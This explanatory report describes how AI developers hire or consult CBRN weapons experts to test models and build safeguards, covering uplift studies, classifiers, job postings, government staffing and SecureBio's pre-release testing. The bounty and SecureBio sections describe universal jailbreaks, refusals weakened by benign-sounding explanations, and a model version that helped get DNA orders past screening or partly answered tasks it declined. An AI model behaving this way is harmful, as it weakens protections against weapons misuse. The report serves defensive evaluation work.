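# Hiring weapons specialists or consulting outside experts: how AI developers guard against catastrophic misuse

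## Why AI developers need weapons specialists

AI developers test their advanced models for dangerous abilities before releasing them to the public. Much of that testing concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. (A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion.) Some companies also include high-yield explosives. Developers fear that a model good enough to tutor a chemistry student could also tutor someone who wants to kill people. To find out whether a model gives such help, and to build safeguards that block it, a developer needs people who understand the weapons. It can employ them, pay them for a few days of testing, contract an independent organisation, or work with a government.

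Most of the knowledge in question is dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and hostile uses. Chivers (2026), in *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*, relayed a Google DeepMind researcher's warning that the information AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon". A developer therefore cannot make its model refuse to discuss biology without failing every medical researcher who uses it. A scientific career doesn't prove good intentions, however. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced that it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons development*.

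### Judging an answer

A machine-learning engineer can see whether a model answered a dangerous question or refused, but may not know whether the answer is correct. When outside experts tested GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in March 2023, they found that its wrong answers often looked persuasive and that longer answers were more likely to contain mistakes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report published with the model, notes that GPT-4 also repeated popular misconceptions about radioactivity, which an engineer who held the same misconceptions would miss.

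An engineer without weapons expertise also cannot tell whether an answer is complete, because only someone who knows all the necessary information will notice that a piece is missing. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) explains that doing harm often requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information, and that one harmful-sounding output is not enough.

Evaluators also have to judge whether the answer adds anything to what a search engine would turn up. People in the field call this uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with the other means they already have. For example, a chatbot that recites a correct bread recipe gives almost no uplift to a home baker with a shelf of cookbooks. A chatbot that looks at a photograph of the baker's flat loaf and works out that the dough was too cold may give quite a lot. Both answers are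 correct, so seeing the difference requires knowing what the baker already had and where bakers usually go wrong.

With weapons, it matters where people usually fail, because help with the easy steps changes little. For biological weapons, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson et al., 2025) counts the skill to carry out complex laboratory procedures among the main barriers, and describes a large gap between designing a threat with an AI system and executing the design. Two studies from February 2026 show how wide that gap can be. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), biology novices worked on written and computer-based problems, and those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong,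 Kleinman et al., 2026), 153 novices worked in a real laboratory for eight weeks. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those without, which is not a significant difference. The AI group did tend to get further through the intermediate steps, and the trial used models from mid-2025 and had so few finishers that it could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, nobody could have predicted the laboratory result from the written scores.

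Measuring uplift carefully takes a lot of specialist labour. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights had 527 people with little relevant training write attack plans for invented scenarios. One group used an unreleased model, another used only a search engine, and a third wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Technical experts graded each step for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. A second panel, from fields such as terrorism research, the military and law enforcement, judged whether the plotter could carry out the practical side without getting caught. None of the graders knew which plans the model had helped with. The team counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically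 significant and at least a tenth of the grading scale, both for plans written from scratch and for revised ones.

For all four weapon types, the experts rated some of the model's instruction as equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate, from 19% of the sample for biological weapons to 69% for chemical weapons. Yet the study found material uplift only for radiological weapons. Someone who just counted expert-sounding answers would have raised alarms about the other three that the comparison didn't support. The experts' grades are also predictions, because nobody carried out the plans. After the developers retrained the model and updated its filters, it stayed below the thresholds on a repeat test.

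Experts have limits as judges too. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, novices with AI beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The team concluded that even human experts are losing the ability to evaluate these models reliably. Still, the thresholds developers now use make specialists harder to do without. In 2026 Anthropic judged that its model Claude Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Probably only people close to that level of expertise could check the second judgment, and there are few of them. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment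 of the public evidence, estimated that the key evaluations relied on possibly fewer than ten experts, including three for chemical weapons.

### What the specialists work with

Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary would. A weapons specialist on a red team tries to get forbidden help from the model and then judges its responses. OpenAI uses the term only for attempts to break particular safeguards and treats expert measurement of what a model can do as a separate exercise. Other developers and researchers use the term for both.

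To measure what a model can do, testers often want a version with some or all safeguards removed. If the public version refuses a question, the tester learns only that the safeguards worked this time, not what the model would have said if they had failed. OpenAI calls its unguarded version "helpful-only" because it answers any request, even a harmful one. Testing this way seems sensible because safeguards do fail. In a study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information out of ordinary models.

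A classifier is a separate AI system that labels conversations as concerning or benign, so that the developer can block or review the concerning ones. Deciding which conversations about dual-use knowledge are concerning takes expertise. Anthropic found in 2023 that classifiers could make it harder for an attacker to collect the many pieces of expert-level information needed to cause harm.

### Four arrangements

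Developers get this expertise from four sources. They employ staff specialists, and they pay outside experts a fee or a bounty to test or advise. Independent evaluators are organisations that test models with their own methods, usually under contract. Government partners are public bodies that test models or share what they know about threats. The table shows the normal arrangement for each, though contracts vary.

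| Arrangement | Who pays | Who owns the findings | Sees unguarded models? | Sees user conversations? | Sees state secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff specialist | The developer | The developer | Yes | Yes, if the job includes monitoring | No |
| Outside expert | The developer | Usually the developer | Sometimes | No | No |
| Independent evaluator | Usually the developer | Depends on the contract; the developer may have to approve publication | Sometimes | No | No |
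| Government partner | The taxpayer | The government, which reports to the developer | By agreement | No | Yes, if its staff hold clearances |

Ownership of the findings is the least clear point. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from the company's contracts with testers. Testers sign non-disclosure agreements. They may use their results in non-commercial research, but OpenAI must first approve the text in writing, and anything an unreleased model produced counts as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, whatever the result, though some decline.

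How much access outside experts get depends on the task. By default, OpenAI gives them the model that the public will get, but it gives them more access when a test needs it. For two 2025 releases, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it let a panel of biology experts try their own scenarios on a model without safeguards and score how much its help would benefit a novice compared with someone like themselves. Government institutes can also get deeper access. OpenAI says it gave the UK's AI Security Institute non-public resources to test its biological safeguards. A developer can also use several arrangements for one model. The contents list of one Anthropic system card has separate entries for expert red teaming, red teaming with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and external testing by the UK institute.

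### The GPT-4 testing of 2022–23

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including law, education, chemistry, biological risk and nuclear risk. Murgia (2023) interviewed over a dozen of them for *OpenAI's red team*, published in the Financial Times. They each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and most earned about $100 an hour. OpenAI conceded that its selection leaned towards highly educated people and English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what the experts looked for.

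OpenAI wanted to know whether GPT-4 could give someone the information needed to develop, acquire or disperse a CBRN weapon. Testers had early versions with minimal safeguards and later ones with safeguards still in development. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations who studies how AI affects the risk of unintended war, spent about ten hours on the testing, mostly with the version she called "non-safety". She told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do...*, that she was looking for anything that made the system much more dangerous than Google. Other testers knew about chemical weapons or verifying nuclear warheads.

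The testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, sometimes by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But Gaulkin wrote that speed was not rigorously tested, so the saving is best read as an impression. OpenAI concluded that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, since an attacker would still need materials and equipment that export controls and licences make hard to get. It saw the main danger in the model's ability to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow. The model could also criticise a user's plan for acquiring materials. But many of its answers were too vague to use, were impractical, or contained errors that could have set an attacker back.

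According to OpenAI's report, the red team could not get GPT-4 to engineer new biochemical substances. But Andrew White, a chemical engineer on the team, told Murgia that he had used the model to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon. The discrepancy may be because White had connected GPT-4 to outside sources of information through plug-ins. Kahn came away from the testing fairly calm and said, "I didn't think it was that scary."

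In July 2023 Anthropic described more than 150 hours of similar work with biosecurity experts and said it was building up a research team to continue it. By 2026 developers were recruiting for permanent posts. Axios' *Help wanted* reported 32 misuse-prevention openings at Anthropic, and *Google's DeepMind Quietly Hiring Nuclear Physicists* (Wilkins, 2026) reported a vacancy on Google DeepMind's CBRN and explosives team.

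### Access, secrecy, independence and speed

The GPT-4 exercise already raised the questions on which the four arrangements differ. One is access, since what testers find depends on which version of the system they can use, as White's result illustrates. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the trade-off. An early model without safeguards can reveal emerging abilities but behaves differently from the product people will use. Testers can examine the finished product after release, but by then users already have it.

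OpenAI's published report included sample exchanges on hate speech and disinformation but very little on weapons. Sarah Shoker, the OpenAI researcher credited with the weapons work, wrote that the aim was to inform good-faith readers "without informing bad actors". This secrecy means outsiders can't check the conclusions. Adding more testers also carries a risk, because a tester who finds a new way around the safeguards knows something an attacker would want.

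John Burden, a Cambridge researcher, praised the exercise but worried about independence. He told Gaulkin that internal testing can create pressure to "shove things under the rug". Outside testers feel less of that pressure, but they are only partly independent if they need the developer's approval to publish.

Speed is a reason to hire specialists rather than consult outside experts. Anthropic expected to need more than 100 hours of expert time for each subject, and Gupta and colleagues had to invite over 7,000 people to recruit 527. Developers also keep changing their models, and Ahmad and colleagues warned that findings from an early version may be obsolete by the time the updated system is ready. A specialist on staff can rerun the same questions on the updated system, which an outside expert with a ten-hour contract may never see.

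## What specialists on the payroll do

Job advertisements are the best public record of what weapons specialists do inside AI companies, because a developer can keep its test results confidential but has to tell applicants what the work is. However, the advertisements don't show whom a company hired or how well that person does the job.

Anthropic's job listing *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) drew press attention in early 2026. Anthropic offered $245,000 to $285,000 a year for someone to test its models on chemical weapons and explosives, check user traffic for violations and respond to dangerous queries. It preferred candidates with a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field and 5–8 or more years in chemical weapons or explosives defence, but the formal minimum was a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience. The BBC reported on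 the post and a similar one at OpenAI in March, according to Semafor's *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026).

The 32 openings that Axios counted at Anthropic in July 2026 covered financial scams and cybercrime as well as weapons. The job titles are blunt (one is "Radiological & Nuclear Harms"), and a spokesperson said naming the exact harm helps the company recruit the right people.

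OpenAI hires separately for weapons knowledge and for test engineering. It wants its *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* to have at least 8 years of technical CBRN experience. Its posting for *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks* is for research engineers who can build and maintain evaluations, and it lists no weapons background.

### One chemistry question, six steps

The following case is invented, but the duties in it come from the job advertisements. A user types, "My reaction works in a small flask but overheats when I make ten times as much. What should I change?" A student, a soap maker or an engineer at a dye factory might ask this. The user doesn't mention a weapon, but wants help at a point where inexperienced people get stuck.

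The work starts with a threat model, an account of who might try to build a weapon, what they would have to obtain and do, and where they would probably fail. Anthropic's policy manager writes threat models for chemical weapons and explosives, covering each stage from raw materials to finished weapon. OpenAI expects its red teaming specialist to think the same way about planning, buying, troubleshooting and use. The flask question is an example of troubleshooting. A chemist knows that larger batches cause trouble for legitimate factories as well as for amateurs with bad intentions, so listing "overheating" as a danger sign would be useless. The threat model has to specify which products would make the question alarming and what else the user would probably be asking about.

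Next, somebody has to turn the threat model into a test. OpenAI puts its researcher in charge of the question sets, the marking schemes and guidance on what score should worry the company. The test might include the plain flask question and several versions in which an invented user lets slip that the product is dangerous. An engineer can put all of them to an unguarded model in an afternoon, but it takes a chemist to mark the answers. The researcher also maintains the old tests so that they don't "stale or silently regress", since a test that every new model passes no longer measures anything.

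The company also needs a rule for what the public model should do with the question. OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager* describes a person who writes the policies on chemical and biological topics and sorts the risks into categories for training data, tests and monitoring. OpenAI's *Product Policy Biosecurity Policy Manager* adds a rough scale for biology, from broadly beneficial help through riskier dual-use support to activity that the company should restrict or forbid. The plain flask question belongs at the harmless end, so the model should answer it, but the question moves to the other end if the user names a toxic product. A user who wants more and more specific help but won't name the product is harder to place, because they might be a poisoner or a chemist with a trade secret. Developers sometimes draw the line in the wrong place. In August 2026 Anthropic loosened the biological restrictions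 on its most powerful model after researchers complained that they were too strict, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026).

A classifier usually has to learn from labelled examples rather than a written policy, so the specialist labels many versions of the flask question, most of them benign and some concerning, and engineers train the classifier on them. Anthropic's *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026) prefers candidates who can reason about precision and recall in rare, high-consequence categories. Recall is the share of concerning conversations that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are real. If 100 conversations in a million are concerning, and the classifier catches 90 of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand of the rest, its recall is 90%. It also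 raises about 1,000 false alarms, so its precision is only about 8%. Making the classifier less sensitive would spare more innocent chemists but miss more of the 100 concerning conversations, so someone who knows how bad a miss could be has to choose the setting.

Konrad (2026) described a false alarm in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?* Claude refused to help Konrad find other AI start-ups with jobs like these until the search was narrower.

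Suppose the classifier flags the flask question because the same user asked yesterday how to buy a restricted chemical without a licence. An enforcement analyst then opens the conversation. Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Chem & Explosives Harms* (2026) describes the job as reading real exchanges and deciding quickly whether they are benign research or "a credible attempt at harm". Anthropic's *Safeguards Enforcement Analyst, Radiological & Nuclear Harms* (2026) describes nearly the same work for nuclear subjects. The analyst can learn very little from the flask question alone. OpenAI wants its biosecurity manager to think about "actor, environment, and trajectory" as well as the words of a request, which means asking who the user is, what institution supervises them and how their questions have changed. A flavouring company that has asked about flavourings for months probably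 has an innocent explanation for the licence question, but an account that has drifted from general chemistry towards poisons is more worrying.

The analyst who makes this first decision does not have to be a weapons expert. Anthropic requires experience in content moderation or policy enforcement, plus a chemistry-related degree or relevant work, and lists expertise in chemical and explosives defence only as preferred. An analyst with this background may be better at recognising suspicious behaviour than suspicious chemistry, so difficult cases have to go to a specialist.

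Then the user mentions a building and a date, and the case becomes urgent. Anthropic's analysts and policy staff share on-call duty, and its chemical weapons manager handles urgent cases involving dangerous queries. That night the manager mainly has to judge whether this person could really make the product with what they have and what the model has told them. The analyst documents the evidence for a decision about the account. Anthropic also recruits investigators to detect and disrupt this kind of misuse (*Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator*, 2026), and they could check whether the user has other accounts. Afterwards the specialist revises the threat model. In this case the useful warning was the licence question, without which the flask question would have been meaningless.

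### What the posts pay

The best-paid posts at both companies are in research. Anthropic offers $315,000 to $340,000 for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, CBRN (Rad/Nuke)* who combines nuclear expertise with machine learning. Axios reported base pay of $295,000 to $445,000 for OpenAI's biological and chemical risk researcher, and Konrad found a more senior research lead post there paying over $460,000 plus equity. Seniority explains some of the gap, but a weapons scientist who can't build machine-learning systems still seems to earn less than a colleague who can.

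| Post | Background the developer wants | Annual salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: policy manager, chemical weapons and explosives | Preferably a doctorate and 5–8+ years in weapons or explosives defence | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic: enforcement analyst, chemicals and explosives | Content moderation or enforcement; chemistry degree or relevant work | $245,000–285,000 |
| Anthropic: policy manager, conventional weapons | Applied expertise in weapons systems | $245,000–285,000 |
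| Anthropic: nuclear and radiological researcher | Nuclear expertise and machine learning | $315,000–340,000 |
| OpenAI: biosafety red teaming specialist | At least 8 years' technical CBRN experience | $158,400–320,000 |
| OpenAI: model policy manager | Chemistry, biology or biosecurity | $207,000–295,000 |
| OpenAI: biosecurity policy manager | 7+ years in biosecurity, life sciences or a related field | $261,000–290,000 |

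### The case for employing them

The best reason to put a specialist on the payroll is the fifth step, the review of user conversations. An analyst on staff sees what people really ask, over weeks and across a whole account. Outside testers rarely see this and work from scenarios they have made up. A company would find it hard to justify showing its users' private conversations to a changing panel of consultants. However, it is unclear from the advertisements how many plots the reviewers catch or miss. Reviewers also depend heavily on the classifier to flag conversations for them. In the example above, the classifier missed ten concerning conversations that probably nobody would ever read.

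Staff can also work with unreleased models every day, whereas the outsiders who tested GPT-4 had 10 to 40 hours with it. The advantage of this access is mostly time, since OpenAI has shown outside biologists models without safeguards too. Anthropic expects its nuclear researcher to contribute to risk assessments that "directly inform" decisions about releasing a model, but managers can overrule specialists.

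Specialists already on staff can respond faster than consultants, since they can answer a call at night and have no contract to negotiate. Hiring one may take months, though. Konrad saw Anthropic's opening for a chemical weapons specialist in January 2026, and a notice dated 28 April listed the same job at the same salary. Anthropic may have wanted several people, or somebody may have reposted an old notice. But if it was still looking for its first hire, a consultant could have finished a good deal of testing in the meantime.

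The value of a specialist's memory is harder to judge. Someone who has tested three models in a row can notice that the fourth no longer makes a mistake that used to protect the public. A well-maintained set of old tests would also show this, and OpenAI has an engineer maintain its tests. But the tests don't preserve the reasoning behind them, such as why the team dropped a question or which impressive answer turned out to be nonsense. Unless the specialist writes that down, the company loses it when the specialist leaves.

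The last argument is that a company needs its own expert to make good use of outside ones. OpenAI puts its red teaming specialist in charge of its bio bounty programmes, which bring in outside researchers to test the biological safeguards. The specialist reviews applications, invites known experts, revises the challenge questions, and judges how severe and new each finding is before OpenAI pays an award. This division of labour seems only partly right to me. Without such a person, a company could pay for a persuasive but mistaken finding or dismiss a real one. But if one employee chooses the testers, helps write the questions and marks the answers, that employee's blind spots can carry over into the outside testing that should expose them.

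### Too much for one person

Developers give each specialist a broad job. Anthropic's chemical weapons manager also covers explosives, and a good candidate knows how explosives could spread radioactive material. Anthropic seems to accept that few people know all these fields, since it lists experience with both chemical weapons and explosives as a bonus. The conventional weapons post is broader still, and Anthropic describes it as spanning "every weapon class", up to autonomous systems that choose and attack targets without a human's approval. OpenAI's *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* describes a job overseeing all the safeguards for both kinds of weapon.

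One person can coordinate work across such a range but can't judge all of it at an expert's level. Amazon and Nemesys Insights used two separate panels to grade the attack plans in their study. A staff specialist has to recognise when a question falls outside their own field and know whom to call.

Specialists' practical knowledge may also fade. The duties in these advertisements include following new threats, reading conversations and writing policy, but no laboratory or field work. After five years at a desk, a chemist will still know the theory but may be less sure which steps go wrong in practice with current equipment, and judgments of uplift depend on that knowledge. It is unclear how fast this happens, but a developer could slow it by letting specialists spend part of the year in a laboratory.

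Few people are available to hire. Anthropic calls the mix of nuclear security and machine learning "a rare combination" and urges people with only nuclear security experience to apply. The US Department of Homeland Security once had an office for countering weapons of mass destruction. Even that office had just over 250 federal employees and about twice as many contractors, according to Talking Points Memo's *DOGE Poised to Nix WMD Office at DHS*, and many of them presumably worked on training or administration. Citizenship requirements shrink the pool further. Some critics would rather developers didn't hire these specialists at all, because they fear that specialists will feed dangerous knowledge into AI systems.

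### Whether the hiring drains government

If there are so few specialists, each one a company hires might mean one fewer for government. Axios concluded that "talent is flocking to the private sector instead of government", but didn't say how many people had moved. The Next Web's *Anthropic's job ads read like a threat assessment* reports that fewer than one in a hundred people with AI doctorates go into government, but that is little evidence of where experts in nerve agents or anthrax work.

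The companies want people with government experience. Anthropic looks for nuclear researchers who know the programmes of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, or have worked on military efforts against weapons of mass destruction. Konrad noted that the leading AI companies already employ former government agents and counter-terrorism experts.

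But the best-documented departures from government have other causes. Under President Biden, as many as 30 people in the White House worked on biological security. The team shrank after President Trump returned in 2025, and former officials told The Washington Post (in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer) that at times nobody there worked only on biosecurity. Those filling in included a junior fellow without a security clearance and two CIA employees with little expertise in the field. The former officials described cuts and reorganisations, and did not mention job offers from AI companies. A former leader of the White House pandemic office wrote in Think Global Health that the office once had more than 20 experts and that the new administration inherited six. By that account, all six had gone by the end of June 2025, about a year before Anthropic's 32 openings.

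Homeland Security's weapons office was losing experts even earlier. In testimony that Federal News Network reported in 2024, an official named Callahan said that the office had lost over 300 person-years of experience through departures. Callahan also warned that Congress's repeated short extensions of the office made it hard to recruit people who were in demand elsewhere. By May 2026 the office no longer existed, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS CWMD Office to Close* (2026), and its staff and funding had been moved to other parts of the department. Some of those experts may still be doing the same work there. The loss seems more definite at the agency that protects US infrastructure. In GAO's *Chemical Security* (2026), a report by the US government's auditors, chemical industry representatives said that they had lost long-standing contacts with expertise in chemical security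 because of staff reductions.

The government's losses may look worse than they are. Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) warns against treating every reorganisation as evidence of lower preparedness, since administrations have always arranged this work differently, but it agrees that the White House now has too few people to do the work. There has also been some rebuilding. NOTUS reported that the pandemic office got a new head in July 2026.

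On this evidence, the US government pushed out many more specialists than AI companies are known to have hired away. The companies may even have kept some of those specialists' skills in use by hiring them. Private salaries could do harm later, when agencies try to rebuild and have to compete with offers of $245,000 or more. That would also hurt the companies, because they rely on government partners for knowledge that no private employer can have.

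A government can also lose some of an expert's help without the expert resigning. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher rather than a weapons specialist, joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, while remaining a senior adviser at the US government's AI testing centre. To avoid a conflict of interest, Christiano will stay out of all OpenAI matters there and all model evaluations. The centre is poorly placed to absorb this loss. It runs on $10 million a year, has lost other staff and had no permanent leader in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

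### Smaller and open-weight developers

In January 2026 Konrad searched LinkedIn for jobs focused on chemical weapons and explosives at AI start-ups other than Anthropic and found none, though a similar post at OpenAI turned up afterwards. A single search is weak evidence, but the cost of hiring specialists makes the result plausible. At Anthropic's lowest advertised salary for a weapons policy post, three specialists (one for chemical weapons and explosives, one for biology, and one for nuclear and radiological weapons) would cost $735,000 a year, not including benefits or the engineers who turn their advice into software. A start-up with 20 employees is unlikely to spend that much on people who don't work on its product.

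A small company could borrow some of the expertise instead. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic announced that it would share its approach to a nuclear classifier with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Anthropic hoped any developer could use the approach to build similar safeguards with the NNSA. The company said early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations. The shared approach would spare a small developer much of the design work, but the developer would still need the NNSA's time and someone to handle the alarms.

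Open-weight developers publish the trained model itself, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers. The developer can't see those conversations or block an account, and users can leave out the classifier. Any protection has to be built into the model before release, and users can still try to train it away. OpenAI tested leading Chinese open-weight models and said in July 2026 that they seemed to lack the protections that American companies build in, according to the same Washington Post article in The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI competes with the makers of these models, but the finding fits the incentives those makers have. A permanent analyst at an open-weight developer would have few conversations to read, and a few weeks of a good consultant's time before release might be worth more.

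## How outside experts are engaged

A developer that lacks the right specialist can engage outside experts in three ways. It can pay an individual for some hours of testing, offer a prize to approved applicants who get past the safeguards, or contract an independent organisation to run its own tests. The terms in the table come mostly from OpenAI and SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks. Other companies' terms may differ.

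| | Individual consultant | Bounty hunter | Independent evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | A fee (about $100 an hour for most GPT-4 testers) | A prize of up to $50,000, only for full or partial success | Running costs, or no payment |
| Confidentiality | Non-disclosure agreement | Non-disclosure agreement covering prompts, answers, findings and messages | Business secrets and dangerous details stay out of the public report |
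| Model version | Usually the one the public will get, sometimes one with fewer safeguards | The released product with its safeguards on | Unreleased versions, with and without safeguards |
| Time | 10–40 hours each for GPT-4 | Months | About one to three weeks |
| Who chooses the questions | The developer sets the subject and the expert improvises | The developer | The evaluator |
| Who may publish | The expert, if the developer approves the text | Nobody without the developer's permission | The evaluator |

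### Individual consultants

Developers hire individual outside experts mainly to fill gaps in their own teams. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, explains that this gives a company specialist help "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". For example, a company might need an expert on one family of toxins for only a week.

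The people who tested GPT-4 worked on these terms. OpenAI now has a standing pool of testers called the Red Teaming Network. According to OpenAI's *Paris Summit update on voluntary commitments* (2025), the network's members include individual specialists, research institutions and civil society groups, covering biological and chemical threats among other subjects. Researchers could also apply to try models before release through a separate scheme, OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing*.

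Consultants usually bring experience rather than a finished test. This helps in looking for unexpected problems, because someone who has run a laboratory can follow up an odd answer immediately. But if two consultants ask different questions of different versions of a model, nobody can tell whether a difference in the answers comes from the model or the questions. Consultants also have little freedom to discuss what they saw. The Stanford microbiologist David Relman, for example, tested a model under a confidentiality agreement.

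Outside experts can also help without using the model. To test GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics. It gave the model the background to each experiment and asked how likely the result was to support a particular hypothesis (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). The model couldn't have memorised unpublished results, but with only 21, a few lucky guesses would change the score a lot.

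### Bounties

OpenAI launched a bounty on its biological safeguards in July 2025, seeking a universal jailbreak, meaning a single prompt that gets the model to answer every one of a set of questions it should refuse. The first round, OpenAI's *Bio bug bounty*, offered $25,000 for one prompt that worked on all ten questions and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. A later round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, opened in April 2026 with five questions. It covered GPT-5.5 only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, according to heise online's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety*. In July 2026 OpenAI made the bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top prize to $50,000, according to its *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026).

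OpenAI invited people with experience in AI red teaming, security or biosafety to take part in its bounty, so a winner doesn't have to know any virology. OpenAI sets the questions, and writing them is the part that takes biological expertise. A bounty therefore measures how hard the safeguards are to break, but shows almost nothing about how much an answer would help somebody build a weapon.

The bar for the full prize is also higher than the one a real attacker faces. Someone planning harm may need an answer to just one question, and may be willing to use a hundred prompts to get it. OpenAI can pay smaller awards for partial wins, but only at its discretion. An unclaimed prize could mean that the safeguards are strong, or that the best attackers didn't want to risk weeks of unpaid work for a chance at $50,000. Outsiders have little evidence to tell which, because the non-disclosure agreement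 covers even the messages between OpenAI and the participants.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI gave SecureBio access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and received new versions of the model on 6 November. It handed over its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

OpenAI protects its models in two layers. It trains the model to refuse some requests, and separate classifiers can block a conversation even if the model would answer. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) covers versions with both layers, versions with the biological classifiers switched off, and a "railfree" version with neither layer, which OpenAI calls "helpful-only". Switching off only the classifiers let SecureBio see whether the model would refuse if the classifiers failed. The versions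 with both layers were closest to what users would get.

The most important result came from a test of whether an AI agent can get a DNA order past the screening that manufacturers use to catch dangerous sequences.

| Version of GPT-6.2 Astra | Safeguards | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Railfree | None | 0% |
| Classifiers off, first version | Trained refusals only | 2.1% |
| Classifiers off, updated version | Trained refusals only | 100% |
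| Production (three configurations) | Trained refusals and classifiers | 100% |

Earlier OpenAI models, such as GPT-6 Astra, had refused every request in this test with their classifiers off. The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused almost none. Sometimes it swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping. SecureBio thought this reduced the immediate risk, but warned that a user could apply the same help to a harmful sequence. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version, which refused every request.

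An outside organisation can find a fault in an unreleased model quickly enough for the developer to change it. SecureBio recognised the fault because it had run the same test on earlier models. A tester who saw only the 2.1% result, and not the earlier 100%, might have assumed OpenAI had always left this job to the classifiers.

It is less clear how much danger the fault posed. Members of the public would have faced the classifiers, which blocked every request in the test. But attackers sometimes get past classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for customers it trusts. In either case, the first version would have had almost no other protection. OpenAI's own testers may also have already found the problem, in which case the company might have fixed it without SecureBio.

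The perfect score after the fix doesn't prove that the model would refuse the same request in a different form. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it found that a harmless-sounding explanation could weaken some refusals. Evaluators also have to read the answers as well as count refusals, because a model can decline a task and still partly answer it. In an older test on DNA screening, SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 declined all or part of 23% of the tasks but typically submitted a partly correct answer anyway.

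### A test that the model passes and experts fail

SecureBio also measured what GPT-6.2 Astra knows. Its best-known tool for this is the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions about practical laboratory work, often about experiments that have gone wrong. SecureBio and its collaborators built the test from questions supplied by virologists. They wanted to capture tacit knowledge, which people learn in the lab and rarely write down, because a novice with a good library still lacks it. Some questions depend on images. To invent an example, a question might show a dish of cells that should have died but look healthy, and ask which of several explanations are possible. The model has to pick all the correct ones, so partial knowledge isn't enough.

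The questions cover dual-use methods and exclude overtly hazardous topics and general molecular biology. A high score therefore means that the model can solve problems in legitimate virology, and SecureBio infers that it could solve similar problems for someone who intends harm.

The first version of GPT-6.2 Astra with classifiers off scored about 61% on this test, compared with an expert baseline of 21.6%. In April, GPT-5.5 had already scored 52%, higher than every expert who took the test. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that is harder to pass by shortcuts, so it probably wasn't just exploiting clues in the wording. However, it did worse than GPT-6 Astra on SecureBio's tests of molecular biology and of very rare specialist knowledge, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in its biological abilities overall.

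Two details complicate the comparison. SecureBio often gives each expert only part of a test, so the humans and the model don't always answer the same questions. The model's score also excludes any question it refused, so the score reflects the model's knowledge rather than the help a member of the public would get.

### What experts still add

Virologists are still worth paying to test a model that beats them at virology, because the model gets nearly four in ten questions wrong. A novice has no way of telling which ones, but the virologists who wrote the test know because they supplied the answers.

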